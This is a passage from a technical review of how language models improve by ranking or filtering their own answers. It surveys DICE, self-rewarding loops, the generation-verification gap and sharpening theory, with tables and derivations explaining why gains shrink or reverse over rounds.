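| Zephyr-7B-beta | Grading prompt | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 |
| Llama-3-8B-DPO | Implicit reward | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |
| Llama-3-8B-DPO | Grading prompt | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |

Two rounds of DICE raised Zephyr's score by eight points and Llama's by just over nine. More DPO on the old UltraFeedback pairs raised Llama's score by about four points at best, and Zephyr's fell below 5% in the second round. DICE's gains must therefore come largely from the new pairs.

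Chen and colleagues chose some of their settings using AlpacaEval 2 results, which makes the numbers in the table look better than they should. There is still good evidence that the improvement is real, because Arena-Hard scores also rose with the same settings and no further adjustment, from 10.2% to 18.5% for Zephyr and from 22.3% to 39.1% for Llama.

About three quarters of each gain came in the first round. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so Zephyr's second-round gain of 1.7 points could be due to chance. In the third round, both models lost most of their gains but stayed above their starting points. Llama with the grading prompt ended below its starting point, so it is a clearer case of harm than most. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the drop.

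The comparison is somewhat unfair to the grading prompt. Chen and colleagues gave the tuned models no grading examples, though such examples had made a large difference to Llama 2 70B. The five-point scale is also coarse, and Chen and colleagues think it gives little useful signal once most answers are good. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging 11 grades.

### Correcting for length

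The implicit reward had a strong bias towards long answers. In the first Zephyr round, the winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. DICE therefore subtracts a penalty for length and ranks answers by

$$s_\theta(x,y)-\alpha\,|y|$$

where $|y|$ is the number of characters. A search finds the value of $\alpha$ at which winners and losers are about equally long. For Zephyr it was 0.023, which brought the average difference to −21 characters.

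Nearly all of the first-round gain depended on this correction. Without it, and without any replayed UltraFeedback pairs, Zephyr's length-controlled win rate rose only from 12.69% to 13.32%, compared with 18.88% with the correction. The uncorrected model's raw win rate rose from 10.7% to 15.4%, but its answers averaged 2,570 characters. Doubling the penalty shortened answers to 876 characters and lowered the length-controlled win rate from 18.88% to 14.40%.

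So a DPO-tuned model's unaided ranking of its own answers was barely good enough to improve it. The ranking became useful after people supplied the outside knowledge that longer answers aren't necessarily better. Length is easy to measure and correct for, but DICE has no correction for other biases the implicit reward may have, such as overrating a confident tone or a particular layout.

### Replaying the original preference data

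The replayed UltraFeedback pairs matter for a reason that becomes visible when the score is written out for each round. Let $\pi_0$ be the DPO-tuned model, $\pi_{-1}$ its original reference model and $\pi_t$ the model after round $t$. The score in round $t$ is then

$$s_t(x,y)=\beta\log\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)$$

In round one, the score compares the DPO-tuned model with its reference, so it reflects what DPO learned from UltraFeedback. In round two, it compares the round-one model with the DPO-tuned model, so it reflects only what round one changed. If all the round-one labels came from the model's own scores, the second-round score can at best reproduce the first-round ranking, with any errors introduced along the way. Replayed pairs bring the original labels back into the score.

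Zephyr's results fit this. Replay made almost no difference in the first round, when Zephyr scored 19.03% with a half share of replay and 18.88% with none. The second round raised the score to 20.71% with replay but did not improve it without replay.

Llama, the stronger of the two tuned models, needed replay much less. Its best score was 26.93% when it trained only on self-labelled pairs, 27.55% with one-tenth replay of the original labelled data, and 23.59% with one-half. Chen and colleagues think Llama's better answers make the old data less necessary.

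### How good a judge is the implicit reward?

Chen and colleagues compared the implicit reward with GPT-4o on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers and found that the two agreed on 69.8% of them. A separate reward model trained on the same preference data agreed with GPT-4o on 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 comparisons agreed on 65.6%. The implicit reward therefore seems to rank Zephyr's own answers better than either reward model does.

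A controlled experiment gave the opposite result. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained small Pythia models on preferences generated by a known reward function, so they could check whether each choice was correct. They used a separate reward model and the implicit reward from DPO to pick the best and worst of between 2 and 16 answers. The separate model was more accurate for every number of answers tested. Unlike the separate model, the implicit reward could also memorise randomly flipped labels, which suggests that it overfits more easily.

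The disagreement may come from the choice of evaluator. The known reward function was the same type of model as the separate reward model, which could have given the separate reward model an advantage, whereas GPT-4o resembles neither that model nor the implicit reward. For now, the main advantage of the implicit reward is that a DPO-tuned model already provides it.

### Shrinking gains from round to round

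Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, compared each round's model directly with the one before it. Their method, DLMA, started from the pretrained Llama 2 7B with ordinary instruction tuning and no preference training. The model answers each question twice, once under a prompt $p_{+}$ that asks for harmless answers and once under a prompt $p_{-}$ that invites harmful ones. It then scores each answer $a$ to question $q$ by

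$$\log\pi(a\mid p_{+},q)-\log\pi(a\mid p_{-},q)$$

This has the same form as the implicit reward, with two prompts in place of two models. The resulting choices agreed with GPT-4's 77.4% of the time on the model's own answers, but 53.8% of the time on answers from other sources, which is hardly better than chance.

GPT-4 judged the results on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety questions:

| | Wins | Losses | Ties |
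|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 against the start | 55% | 8% | 37% |
| Round 2 against round 1 | 33% | 23% | 44% |
| Round 3 against round 2 | 21% | 18% | 61% |

The margin fell from 47 points to 10 and then to 3. Liu and colleagues normally tested on 2,000 prompts. If they did so here, 3 points is about 60 answers, roughly twice the standard error, so round three was probably still a small improvement. The model had not been through RLHF or DPO before the loop, so gains that shrink from round to round are not limited to models already tuned with those methods.

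### What happens as the two answers converge

The gradient of the DPO loss shows how much a pair of answers can teach. For a single pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y^{-})-s_\theta(x,y^{+})\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)\Big]$$

The factor with $\sigma$ is a weight between 0 and 1. At the start of a DICE round, the model and its reference are identical, so both scores are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The rest of the update depends on the bracket, which raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. If the two answers are the same, the terms in the bracket cancel and the pair does not change the model.

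Wang and colleagues extend this to answers that are merely similar. Let $h^{+}$ and $h^{-}$ be the model's internal representations of the two answers. Under some smoothness assumptions, the size of the bracket is at most

$$C\,\lVert h^{+}-h^{-}\rVert$$

for some finite $C$ that depends on the pair, so the gradient goes to zero as the representations converge.

They also found that over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding on Llama-3.1-8B, the representations of the chosen and rejected answers became more alike, and the gap between the answers' scores, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold. The model still improved, with length-controlled win rates of 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% after successive rounds. The win rate rose 3.7 points from the first round to the second and 2.4 points from the third to the fourth, so the gains shrank far less than the score gap did.

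One reason may be that a small gradient is not a serious problem in itself. Many optimisers, including the RMSprop that Liu and colleagues used, divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a uniform shrinkage. Wrong labels are harder to deal with. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the sign of the bracket, so a mislabelled pair cancels the gradient from a similar pair with the right label. If a share $p$ of otherwise similar pairs has the right label, the average gradient is $2p-1$ times what a perfect judge would give.

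### A worked example

Suppose that the quality of a model's answers to a prompt varies with standard deviation $s$, and that the judge's scores contain random errors with standard deviation $t$. Assume that both follow normal distributions and are independent. The true difference between two answers and the difference the judge sees then have a correlation of $s/\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$, and the chance that they have the same sign is

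$$p=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{s}{t}$$

If the spread in answer quality equals the judge's noise, the judge labels 75% of pairs correctly. If the spread falls to a third of the noise, it labels only 60% correctly. The average push toward the better answer is $2p-1$, where $p$ is the fraction of pairs labeled correctly, so it drops from 50% of the ideal to about 20%.

The correct pairs also become less informative, because the better answer is better by less. On average, the chosen answer's true advantage over the rejected one is proportional to

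$$\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}$$

This falls almost sevenfold when $s$ goes from $t$ to $t/3$. The ninefold drop that Wang and colleagues measured would follow if the spread had started equal to the noise and then shrunk by a factor of about 3.5. A moderate loss of variety can therefore greatly reduce the signal, even if the judge gets no worse.

Two common design choices can raise the share of correct labels. At $s=t/3$, taking the best and worst of 16 answers, as DICE does, raises it from 60% to about 79%. Averaging 11 independent judgements, as in Meta-Rewarding, would raise it to about 77% for a random pair. But both figures assume that the judge's errors are random. If a judge always overrates long answers, averaging 11 of its judgements won't remove the bias, and the top answer out of 16 is likely to be one of the longest. The length difference of 1,031 characters in DICE's uncorrected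 pairs is what one would expect from such a judge.

### Does RLHF make the answers too similar?

Wang and colleagues attribute the convergence to a loss of diversity after reinforcement learning, citing earlier work that includes a 2023 paper by Kirk and colleagues. This explanation is plausible because the ideal tuned model $\pi^{*}$ multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which concentrates the model on high-reward answers, and a smaller $\beta$ concentrates it further. A tuned model would then begin the loop with a smaller $s$ than its pretrained version.

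A model's answers can vary too little even before RLHF. Liu and colleagues use contrasting prompts in DLMA because two answers to the same prompt may not differ enough. A model trained with the full method beat one trained on pairs from a single prompt, 53% to 24%.

But the signal depends on the ratio of $s$ to $t$, and tuning could lower both. A model that follows instructions better may also grade better, as Llama 2 70B did. Gains would then shrink on tuned models only if variety falls faster than the judge's noise. Testing this requires measuring both on the same model before and after RLHF, which none of these papers did. The strong results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-DPO suggest that enough variety often survives tuning.

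### Keeping the bad answers bad

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Temporal Self-Rewarding, keeps the chosen and rejected answers apart. In each round, the current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores them all. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one, and the worst answer from either model becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If one of these scores higher than the chosen answer, it becomes the new chosen answer. The current model then trains on the resulting pairs.

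Two rounds of this took Llama-3.1-8B to a length-controlled win rate of 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, which take about as much computing. Most of the gain came from using old answers as the rejected ones, since that change alone brought the model to 25.7% in four rounds. This supports the idea that convergence was limiting the model's improvement.

Among the models that gained much from self-rewarding, the remedy helped the largest one least. It put Llama-3.1-70B three points above its score with ordinary self-rewarding, Llama-3.1-8B eight points above and Qwen2.5-7B more than twelve. All the starting models had only supervised fine-tuning. The initial answers of a model tuned with RLHF or DPO are already good, so using them as the rejected answers would probably widen the gap between chosen and rejected answers by less.

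### Why a model can get worse

Convergence explains why gains fade, but not why both DICE models got worse in round three. In the worked example, $p$ never drops below one half, so the average update is always in the right direction, even when it is small.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that having slightly more than half of the preference labels correct is not enough to improve a model. They trained a separate reward model on preference data with some of the labels flipped, and used it to label a Pythia model's answers over three rounds of DPO. With 30% of the labels flipped, the final model still won 67% of comparisons with its starting point. With 45% flipped, the model got much worse, winning 24% of comparisons after one round and 17% after three.

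This can happen if a badly trained judge is wrong in consistent ways. Its errors then don't average out over many pairs, and choosing the answers with the most extreme scores selects for them. In DICE's third round, the score was two steps away from the model that DPO had trained on UltraFeedback, so its errors had had time to build up. Chen and colleagues didn't test the judge in each round, so this remains a guess, as does their own suggestion about reused prompts. (Theoretical work on when self-rewarding converges, and experiments with new prompts or other outside information, bear on both guesses.)

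### What AI-judged win rates cannot show

In almost all of these results, one language model judged another's answers, so a rise in win rate can mean that the answers improved or that they matched the judge's preferences more closely. These explanations are especially hard to separate for DICE, because GPT-4 also produced the preference labels in UltraFeedback. Chen and colleagues' Arena-Hard results ease this concern somewhat, since the judge was a Mistral model. But different language models may well all favor thorough, confident answers, and length control removes only one such bias.

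There are few human checks of GPT-4's verdicts. Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and agreed with GPT-4 on the direction of change. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human choices 86% of the time on average. That is accurate enough to support DLMA's first-round result of 55% to 8%, but it gives little support to the 21% to 18% result, since a slight bias in the 14% of cases where GPT-4 and humans disagreed could produce that margin.

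A win rate is also a poor measure of whether the answers are correct. Llama 2 70B's win rate doubled, but its accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on the GSM8K mathematics test and from 57.5% to 53.1% on the ARC-Challenge science questions. Yuan and colleagues think the training prompts had little to do with these skills. Under the same method, Llama-3.1-8B improved slightly on GSM8K, from 53.0% to 55.0%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved in 17 of 18 categories of AlpacaEval prompts, but only a little in mathematics.

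AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard mostly reward helpfulness, so DICE is hard to compare with the trial on Tulu 2 DPO, where half of the correct answers that Tulu lost on HHH Eval were about harmlessness. If Zephyr or Llama-3-8B-DPO had become less harmless while their win rates rose, these benchmarks would probably not have shown it. Yuan and colleagues list the lack of a safety evaluation as a limitation of their work.

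## What does theory say sets the ceiling on self-improvement?

A model that trains only on its own answers learns no new facts about the world, so its improvement has a limit. That limit depends largely on how well the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones, and tuning changes both that ability and the answers. Most of the theory concerns questions with a right answer, so success here means accuracy rather than an AI judge's preference.

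### Does the data processing inequality rule out gains?

The most general argument for a ceiling comes from information theory. Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, measures how much knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, the data processing inequality holds:

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

A successor trained on a language model's answers can't hold more information about a given fact than the original model did. *Step-On-Feet Tuning* used this argument to explain why its models got worse in late rounds.

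A model can hold information that its sampled answers don't fully reflect. Suppose that on every question in a set, a model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of three wrong answers with probability 0.2. A successor that always gives the original model's most likely answer would be right every time, rather than 40% of the time, without any new information.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, answer the inequality in much the same way. They treat the gain as computational because the knowledge is already in the model but hard to reach. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most likely complete answer is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning no known method always does it efficiently. Training can do some of that search in advance.

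Other theorists have redefined information to account for limited computing power. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from the rules and its own games, without human data. The rules and the training algorithm are both short, so by classical measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing, yet it plays at a superhuman level. Finzi and colleagues propose measuring the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, a quantity that computation can increase. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes predictive V-information, an earlier measure that computation can also increase.

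*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves that the data processing inequality fails if information is measured relative to a particular agent's beliefs. Its example is BERT, a language model that converts sentences into lists of numbers. These lists contain no more information than the sentences but are far more useful to other programs.

The classical inequality still holds, so no number of rounds can supply a missing fact. But it applies equally to pretrained models, many of which improve on their own answers, so it can't explain why a tuned model would not improve. It also allows information to be lost but doesn't require it. And the loop in *Step-On-Feet Tuning* wasn't closed, because people and ChatGPT had written the 48 worked examples.

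In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) accept the inequality as a ceiling but say it doesn't determine which methods work below it. They object to closed loops because a change counts as an improvement only relative to some criterion. If one model supplies both the answers and the scores, rising scores may only mean that the model agrees with itself more. So the practical ceiling depends on how good the scores are.

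### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into something measurable. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of model $f$'s answers, which for mathematics is the share that are correct. A judge $g$ gives each answer $y$ to question $x$ a weight $w_g(x,y)$. In the simplest case the weight is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Reweighting the model's answers gives a new distribution:

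$$f[w_g](y\mid x)=\frac{f(y\mid x)\,w_g(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}f(y'\mid x)\,w_g(x,y')}$$

The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in quality:

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f[w_g])-J(f)$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. Training then fits the model to the reweighted distribution. If this step loses at most $\varepsilon$ in quality, the round improves the model by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$.

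Suppose a filter accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers from a model with 40% accuracy, it keeps 32 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of the training data is correct. Out of 100 answers from a model with 90% accuracy, it keeps 72 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so 95% is correct. The filter doubles the odds of a right answer in both cases, but the first model could gain 17 percentage points of accuracy and the second only 5.

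The filter is also likely to work less well on the better model. Song and colleagues note that when a model is already 99% accurate, its few errors are probably very subtle. If 70% of the wrong answers in the second case got past the filter, 72 right answers and 7 wrong ones would remain, and accuracy would rise only from 90% to 91%.

To compare models with different amounts of room to improve, Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. With $J_x$ as accuracy on question $x$, it is

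$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{J_x(f[w_g])-J_x(f)}{1-J_x(f)}\right]$$

In the example, the filter closes 29% of the gap to perfect accuracy for the weaker model and 47% for the stronger one. The stronger model's figure drops to 11% if its remaining errors are subtle.

### How the gap varies with size and task

Song and colleagues measured the gap mainly on pretrained models, to keep the effects of post-training out of the results. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. These are the results, in per cent, for Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, when the model explained its reasoning and then gave a verdict of correct or incorrect:

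| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 4 billion | 50.2 | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| 7 billion | 53.2 | 4.1 | 14.1 |
| 14 billion | 63.9 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| 32 billion | 70.3 | 3.1 | 15.3 |
| 72 billion | 74.6 | 3.6 | 21.8 |

The relative gap mostly rises with model size, and Song and colleagues conjecture that under a suitable judging method it grows in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. Some of that rise would occur even if larger models were no better at judging, because a filter of fixed quality closes more of the remaining distance when accuracy is higher, as the worked example shows. The absolute gap, which limits how many points a round can add, shows no clear trend.

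When Song and colleagues had one model judge another's answers, the generation-verification gap was wider with a stronger judge and narrower with a stronger writer. When a model judges its own answers, tuning may improve it in both roles, so the gap could widen or narrow overall.

The gap varies much more by task than by model size. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it was close to zero for nearly all models, though this doesn't show whether they can recover facts in some other way. On four-by-four sudoku, filtering raised the pretrained Qwen-2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8%, but most other models, including Llama-3 70B, gained nothing, even though checking a sudoku grid is much easier than solving one. A given model may therefore be unable to check answers to a task that is easy to check in principle.

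*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found a similar limit with Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie and the others never do. A four-billion-parameter model improved itself on puzzles with two or three characters, but its own feedback was too poor for it to progress to puzzles with six or eight. The smaller instruction-tuned model gemma-3-1b-it often made correct solutions incorrect when it revised them.

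The sudoku test included a pretrained model and its tuned version, Qwen-2 72B-Instruct. The tuned model started at 8.2% accuracy, slightly below the pretrained model, but its gap was 23.0 points compared with 17.0, so it had more to gain from filtering its own answers. However, the test had only 288 puzzles, and almost any model has plenty of room to improve at 8% accuracy. On mathematics, Song and colleagues found that results for tuned models were noisier and did not always follow the trend with size. They also point out that the developers of some recent models, such as Llama 3.1, had already included self-improvement in the tuning.

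### Why the gap closes after a few rounds

If the filter in the worked example made fresh, independent errors in every round, the odds of a right answer would double each time. Accuracy would rise from 40% to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91%, and approach 100%. If the filter instead always gives the same verdict on the same answer, then after one round the model produces only answers that the filter accepts. The second round removes nothing, and accuracy stays at 57%. The ceiling then depends on the wrong answers that the filter accepts.

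Real models seem to be closer to the second case. Song and colleagues ran the loop on four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On GSM8K the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. On the harder MATH benchmark it took about four rounds. The larger models' repeated verdicts on the same answer also varied little. When the 7B model's score was the probability it gave to the word "Correct", which is the same every time, the gap disappeared after one round.

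The 7B model's pass@k gives more direct evidence that accepted errors are responsible. Over the rounds, it rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$, which means that the model could no longer answer some questions it had occasionally got right. The fall also occurred when the much stronger 72B model was the judge, since that judge also accepts some wrong answers, but not when responses were filtered against the correct answers. Different ways of judging make somewhat different mistakes, so combining them helps. On GSM8K, three methods each gave Qwen-2 72B a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

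Improvement can continue past two or three rounds. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was still improving in its fourth round of Meta-Rewarding, which used new prompts in each round and trained the judge in the first two. Accuracy gains can also overstate the effect of filtering. In the first round, the 7B and 14B models improved by more than the gap because training taught them to put their answers in the required format.

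Under this account, a tuned model may gain less if its developers have already trained it on answers selected by a similar judge, because its first round of self-alignment is then more like a third or fourth. That would apply to Llama 3.1, but less to a model tuned on human preferences for helpful answers, because that tuning may never have used the model's own judgement of mathematics.

### Sharpening

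Huang and colleagues developed a theory of the case where the score is the model's own confidence. They call the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$, although they allow for it to have been through RLHF, and define the reward as $\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$. Substituting this reward into the formula for the best model under RLHF, $\pi^{*}\propto e^{r/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with the starting model as the reference, gives

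$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

If $\beta=1$, training squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, if three answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. These add up to 0.38, so the new probabilities are 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. If the first answer is right, accuracy on this question rises by about 16 percentage points.

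Now suppose the right answer has probability 0.3, a wrong one 0.6 and a second wrong one 0.1. Squaring and rescaling lowers the right answer to 0.20 and raises the leading wrong answer to 0.78. A second round lowers the right answer to 0.06.

Sharpening can lower accuracy even when the model is usually right, because it acts on whole responses. Suppose three different solutions lead to the right result, each with probability 0.2, and a single wrong solution has probability 0.4. The model is right 60% of the time. Squaring these probabilities and renormalizing them reduces that to 43%, because the wrong solution is the most likely single response.

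The main guarantee concerns a simple procedure: sample $N$ responses to each of $n$ prompts, keep the likeliest response to each prompt, and fine-tune on those. Let $y^{*}(x)$ be the response that the starting model finds likeliest. How hard it is to find depends on the coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^{*}(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

This is the average number of samples needed before the likeliest response turns up. If that response has probability 0.02, it takes 50 samples on average. With $N=N^{*}\log(2/\delta)$, Huang and colleagues prove that the trained model $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\rho$,

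$$\Pr_x\big[\hat\pi(y^{*}(x)\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\rho)}{\delta\,n}+\frac{C_{\text{cov}}}{N^{*}}$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the new model gives the starting model's most likely response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. The sign $\lesssim$ hides constant factors, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models training could produce. More prompts shrink the first term, and more samples per prompt shrink the second. Huang and colleagues also prove that any method that learns about the starting model only by sampling responses and reading their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples that grows with $C_{\text{cov}}$.

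The guarantee assumes that some model in the available class can reproduce the selected responses, and it is useful only if $C_{\text{cov}}$ is not enormous. A version that uses reinforcement learning also requires the most likely response to be more probable than every other response by some fixed factor. None of these assumptions requires the most likely response to be correct. Ideal sharpening can therefore add at most the share of prompts on which the most likely response is right, minus the model's current accuracy.

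This predicts that sharpening a model that is already tuned will produce fast but small gains. RLHF concentrates probability on fewer responses, which lowers $C_{\text{cov}}$ and makes the model's most likely response easier to find. It also leaves less room for improvement, because if a model already gives that response 95% of the time, sharpening can change at most the other 5%.

The experiments suggest that many tuned models are still far from that point. Huang and colleagues tested only models that were already fine-tuned, mostly instruction-tuned ones such as Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini. Choosing the likeliest of 50 responses beat ordinary sampling for every model and task, but it did not always beat greedy decoding, a stronger baseline that picks the likeliest token at each step. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct sometimes got worse with more samples because its confidence predicted correctness poorly.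 GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct also got worse with more samples on GSM8K, because its likeliest answers were too short to include proper reasoning.

Training on the selected responses raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy relative to greedy decoding by 19% on MATH, 12% on ProntoQA (a set of logic questions) and only 2% on GSM8K. These figures overstate the typical gain, because Huang and colleagues picked combinations of model and task that looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run. They still show that a tuned model can improve by training on its own unlabelled answers.

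### What the convergence guarantees cover

Huang and colleagues analysed a single round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends the theory to many, with the current model's log-probability as the reward in each. If every update were exact, the exponents would multiply:

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)^{(1+1/\beta)^{T}}$$

With $\beta=1$, the exponent is 2 after one round, 4 after two and 8 after three. The ranking of the responses never changes, so extra rounds bring the model closer to the ceiling that one round of perfect sharpening would have reached, but do not raise that ceiling.

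Real updates use a limited number of samples and contain errors. Let $F_T$ be the share of prompts on which the model after $T$ rounds gives its own favourite response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. With $n$ examples per round, the paper proves that with high probability

$$F_T\lesssim\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}},\qquad A=c^{-1/2},\qquad B_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+(nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

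$\kappa_0$ is another name for the starting model's coverage coefficient, and $\gamma$ measures the smallest lead of a favourite response over the runner-up. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite on any prompt in any round. The term $B_T$ depends on the starting model and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The paper uses this decay to explain why self-rewarding can overcome a poor start, even though a single round can fail at a rate of roughly $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$.

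The paper's definitions weaken that explanation. Since $c$ covers the starting model as well as the later ones, $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$. So $B_T$ is never larger than $A$, even when $T=1$, and extra rounds can't reduce the bound by more than half. The number of examples per round matters much more.

The guarantee also concerns the final model's confidence in its own top answer, which may be wrong. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time fully satisfies it, and some experiments with confidence rewards have ended in that kind of collapse. Yang and colleagues describe a stronger result, RL-STaR, which proves that a loop converges to the best possible policy if the pretrained model is good enough. But it applies to STaR, which checks the model's answers against known correct ones.

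A tuned model that is already confident starts with $\kappa_0$ close to 1. The theory then predicts that the loop will settle quickly, but it can't predict whether accuracy will rise or fall.

### The solver-verifier model

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to describe the whole course of training with two equations. Their solver uncertainty $U_s$ is the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over ordinary sampled answers. Their verifier uncertainty $U_v$ is the same average over selected answers. To select an answer, the model writes 16, discards those it rates poorly and keeps the one with the highest probability per token. Lower values mean more confidence. The difference $G=U_s-U_v$ drives the change in both:

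$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha(kG-b),\qquad\frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta(kG-b)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO) set how fast the two respond, $t$ counts passes through the training prompts, and $k$ and $b$ describe how strongly the gap drives training. Sun and colleagues assume that $\alpha>\beta$, so that the solver catches up with the verifier. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for $G$ alone, with the solution

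$$G(t)=\frac{b}{k}+\left(G_0-\frac{b}{k}\right)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}$$

The gap shrinks exponentially towards $b/k$, which need not be zero. Solver uncertainty levels off at

$$U_s(\infty)=U_s(0)-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G_0-\frac{b}{k}\right)$$

These curves fitted ten passes of training on small Phi and Llama models well, with $R^2$ above 0.9 in the main tests, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is only limited support for the model, because an exponential curve fits almost anything that falls and then levels off. Sun and colleagues also checked that the gap's rate of change was roughly proportional to its distance from the limit, which is a slightly better test of the mechanism. They describe the model as phenomenological and do not derive it from how neural networks learn.

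Accuracy usually rose as uncertainty fell. On the questions it had trained on without seeing the answers, Phi-4-mini went from 30% to 45% on MATH and from 73% to 89% on GSM8K. But after several passes on MATH, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell along with its uncertainty. The same happened to Phi-3-mini when it judged answers only as true or false. Sun and colleagues suspect that the selected answers included confident mistakes. The equations can't represent this harm because they track only confidence.

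The formula for the limit has an odd consequence for tuned models. Writing $G_0$ as $U_s(0)-U_v(0)$ turns it into

$$U_s(\infty)=\frac{\alpha\,U_v(0)-\beta\,U_s(0)+\alpha b/k}{\alpha-\beta}$$

If the verifier and the constants stay the same, a solver that starts out worse ends up better, because a wider gap between solver and verifier drives more training. Taken literally, this means that tuning which improves a model's answers, but not its ability to choose among them, would lower its final performance. That is hard to believe, and the constants probably change when developers tune a model.

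Sun and colleagues tested that by running the loop on three versions of a one-billion-parameter model with the Llama 2 architecture. The first had ordinary pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The second also had extra pretraining on mathematics before its fine-tuning, and the third had reinforcement learning as well. The first had the widest initial gap and a fitted $\alpha$ of 146.3, compared with 16.0 for the third.

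This is close to the controlled comparison that the self-ranking experiments lacked, and it supports the claim that gains are smaller when the starting model is already tuned. But it doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the extra mathematics, which the first version didn't have. A low $\alpha$ means only that uncertainty falls slowly, and Phi-3.5-mini's results on MATH show that accuracy can move the other way.

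## Do confidence and majority-vote rewards help less after instruction tuning?

Sharpening theory predicts that rewarding a tuned model for confidence will help little, because the model already concentrates its probability on a few answers. This fits the closest test so far, in which a confidence reward improved a pretrained model for a while but made its tuned version worse from the start. However, nearly all of the pretrained model's gain came from formatting its answers correctly, and some other tuned models have done better.

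### Rewards without an answer key

In reinforcement learning for mathematics, the usual reward is 1 if an answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. The methods in this section use similar algorithms but compute the reward from the model's own output. Many of them use GRPO, in which the model writes a group of $G$ answers to each problem and training compares them with each other. An answer with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

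$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where sd is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, used self-certainty as the only reward. It measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

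$$r_{\text{cert}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\text{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

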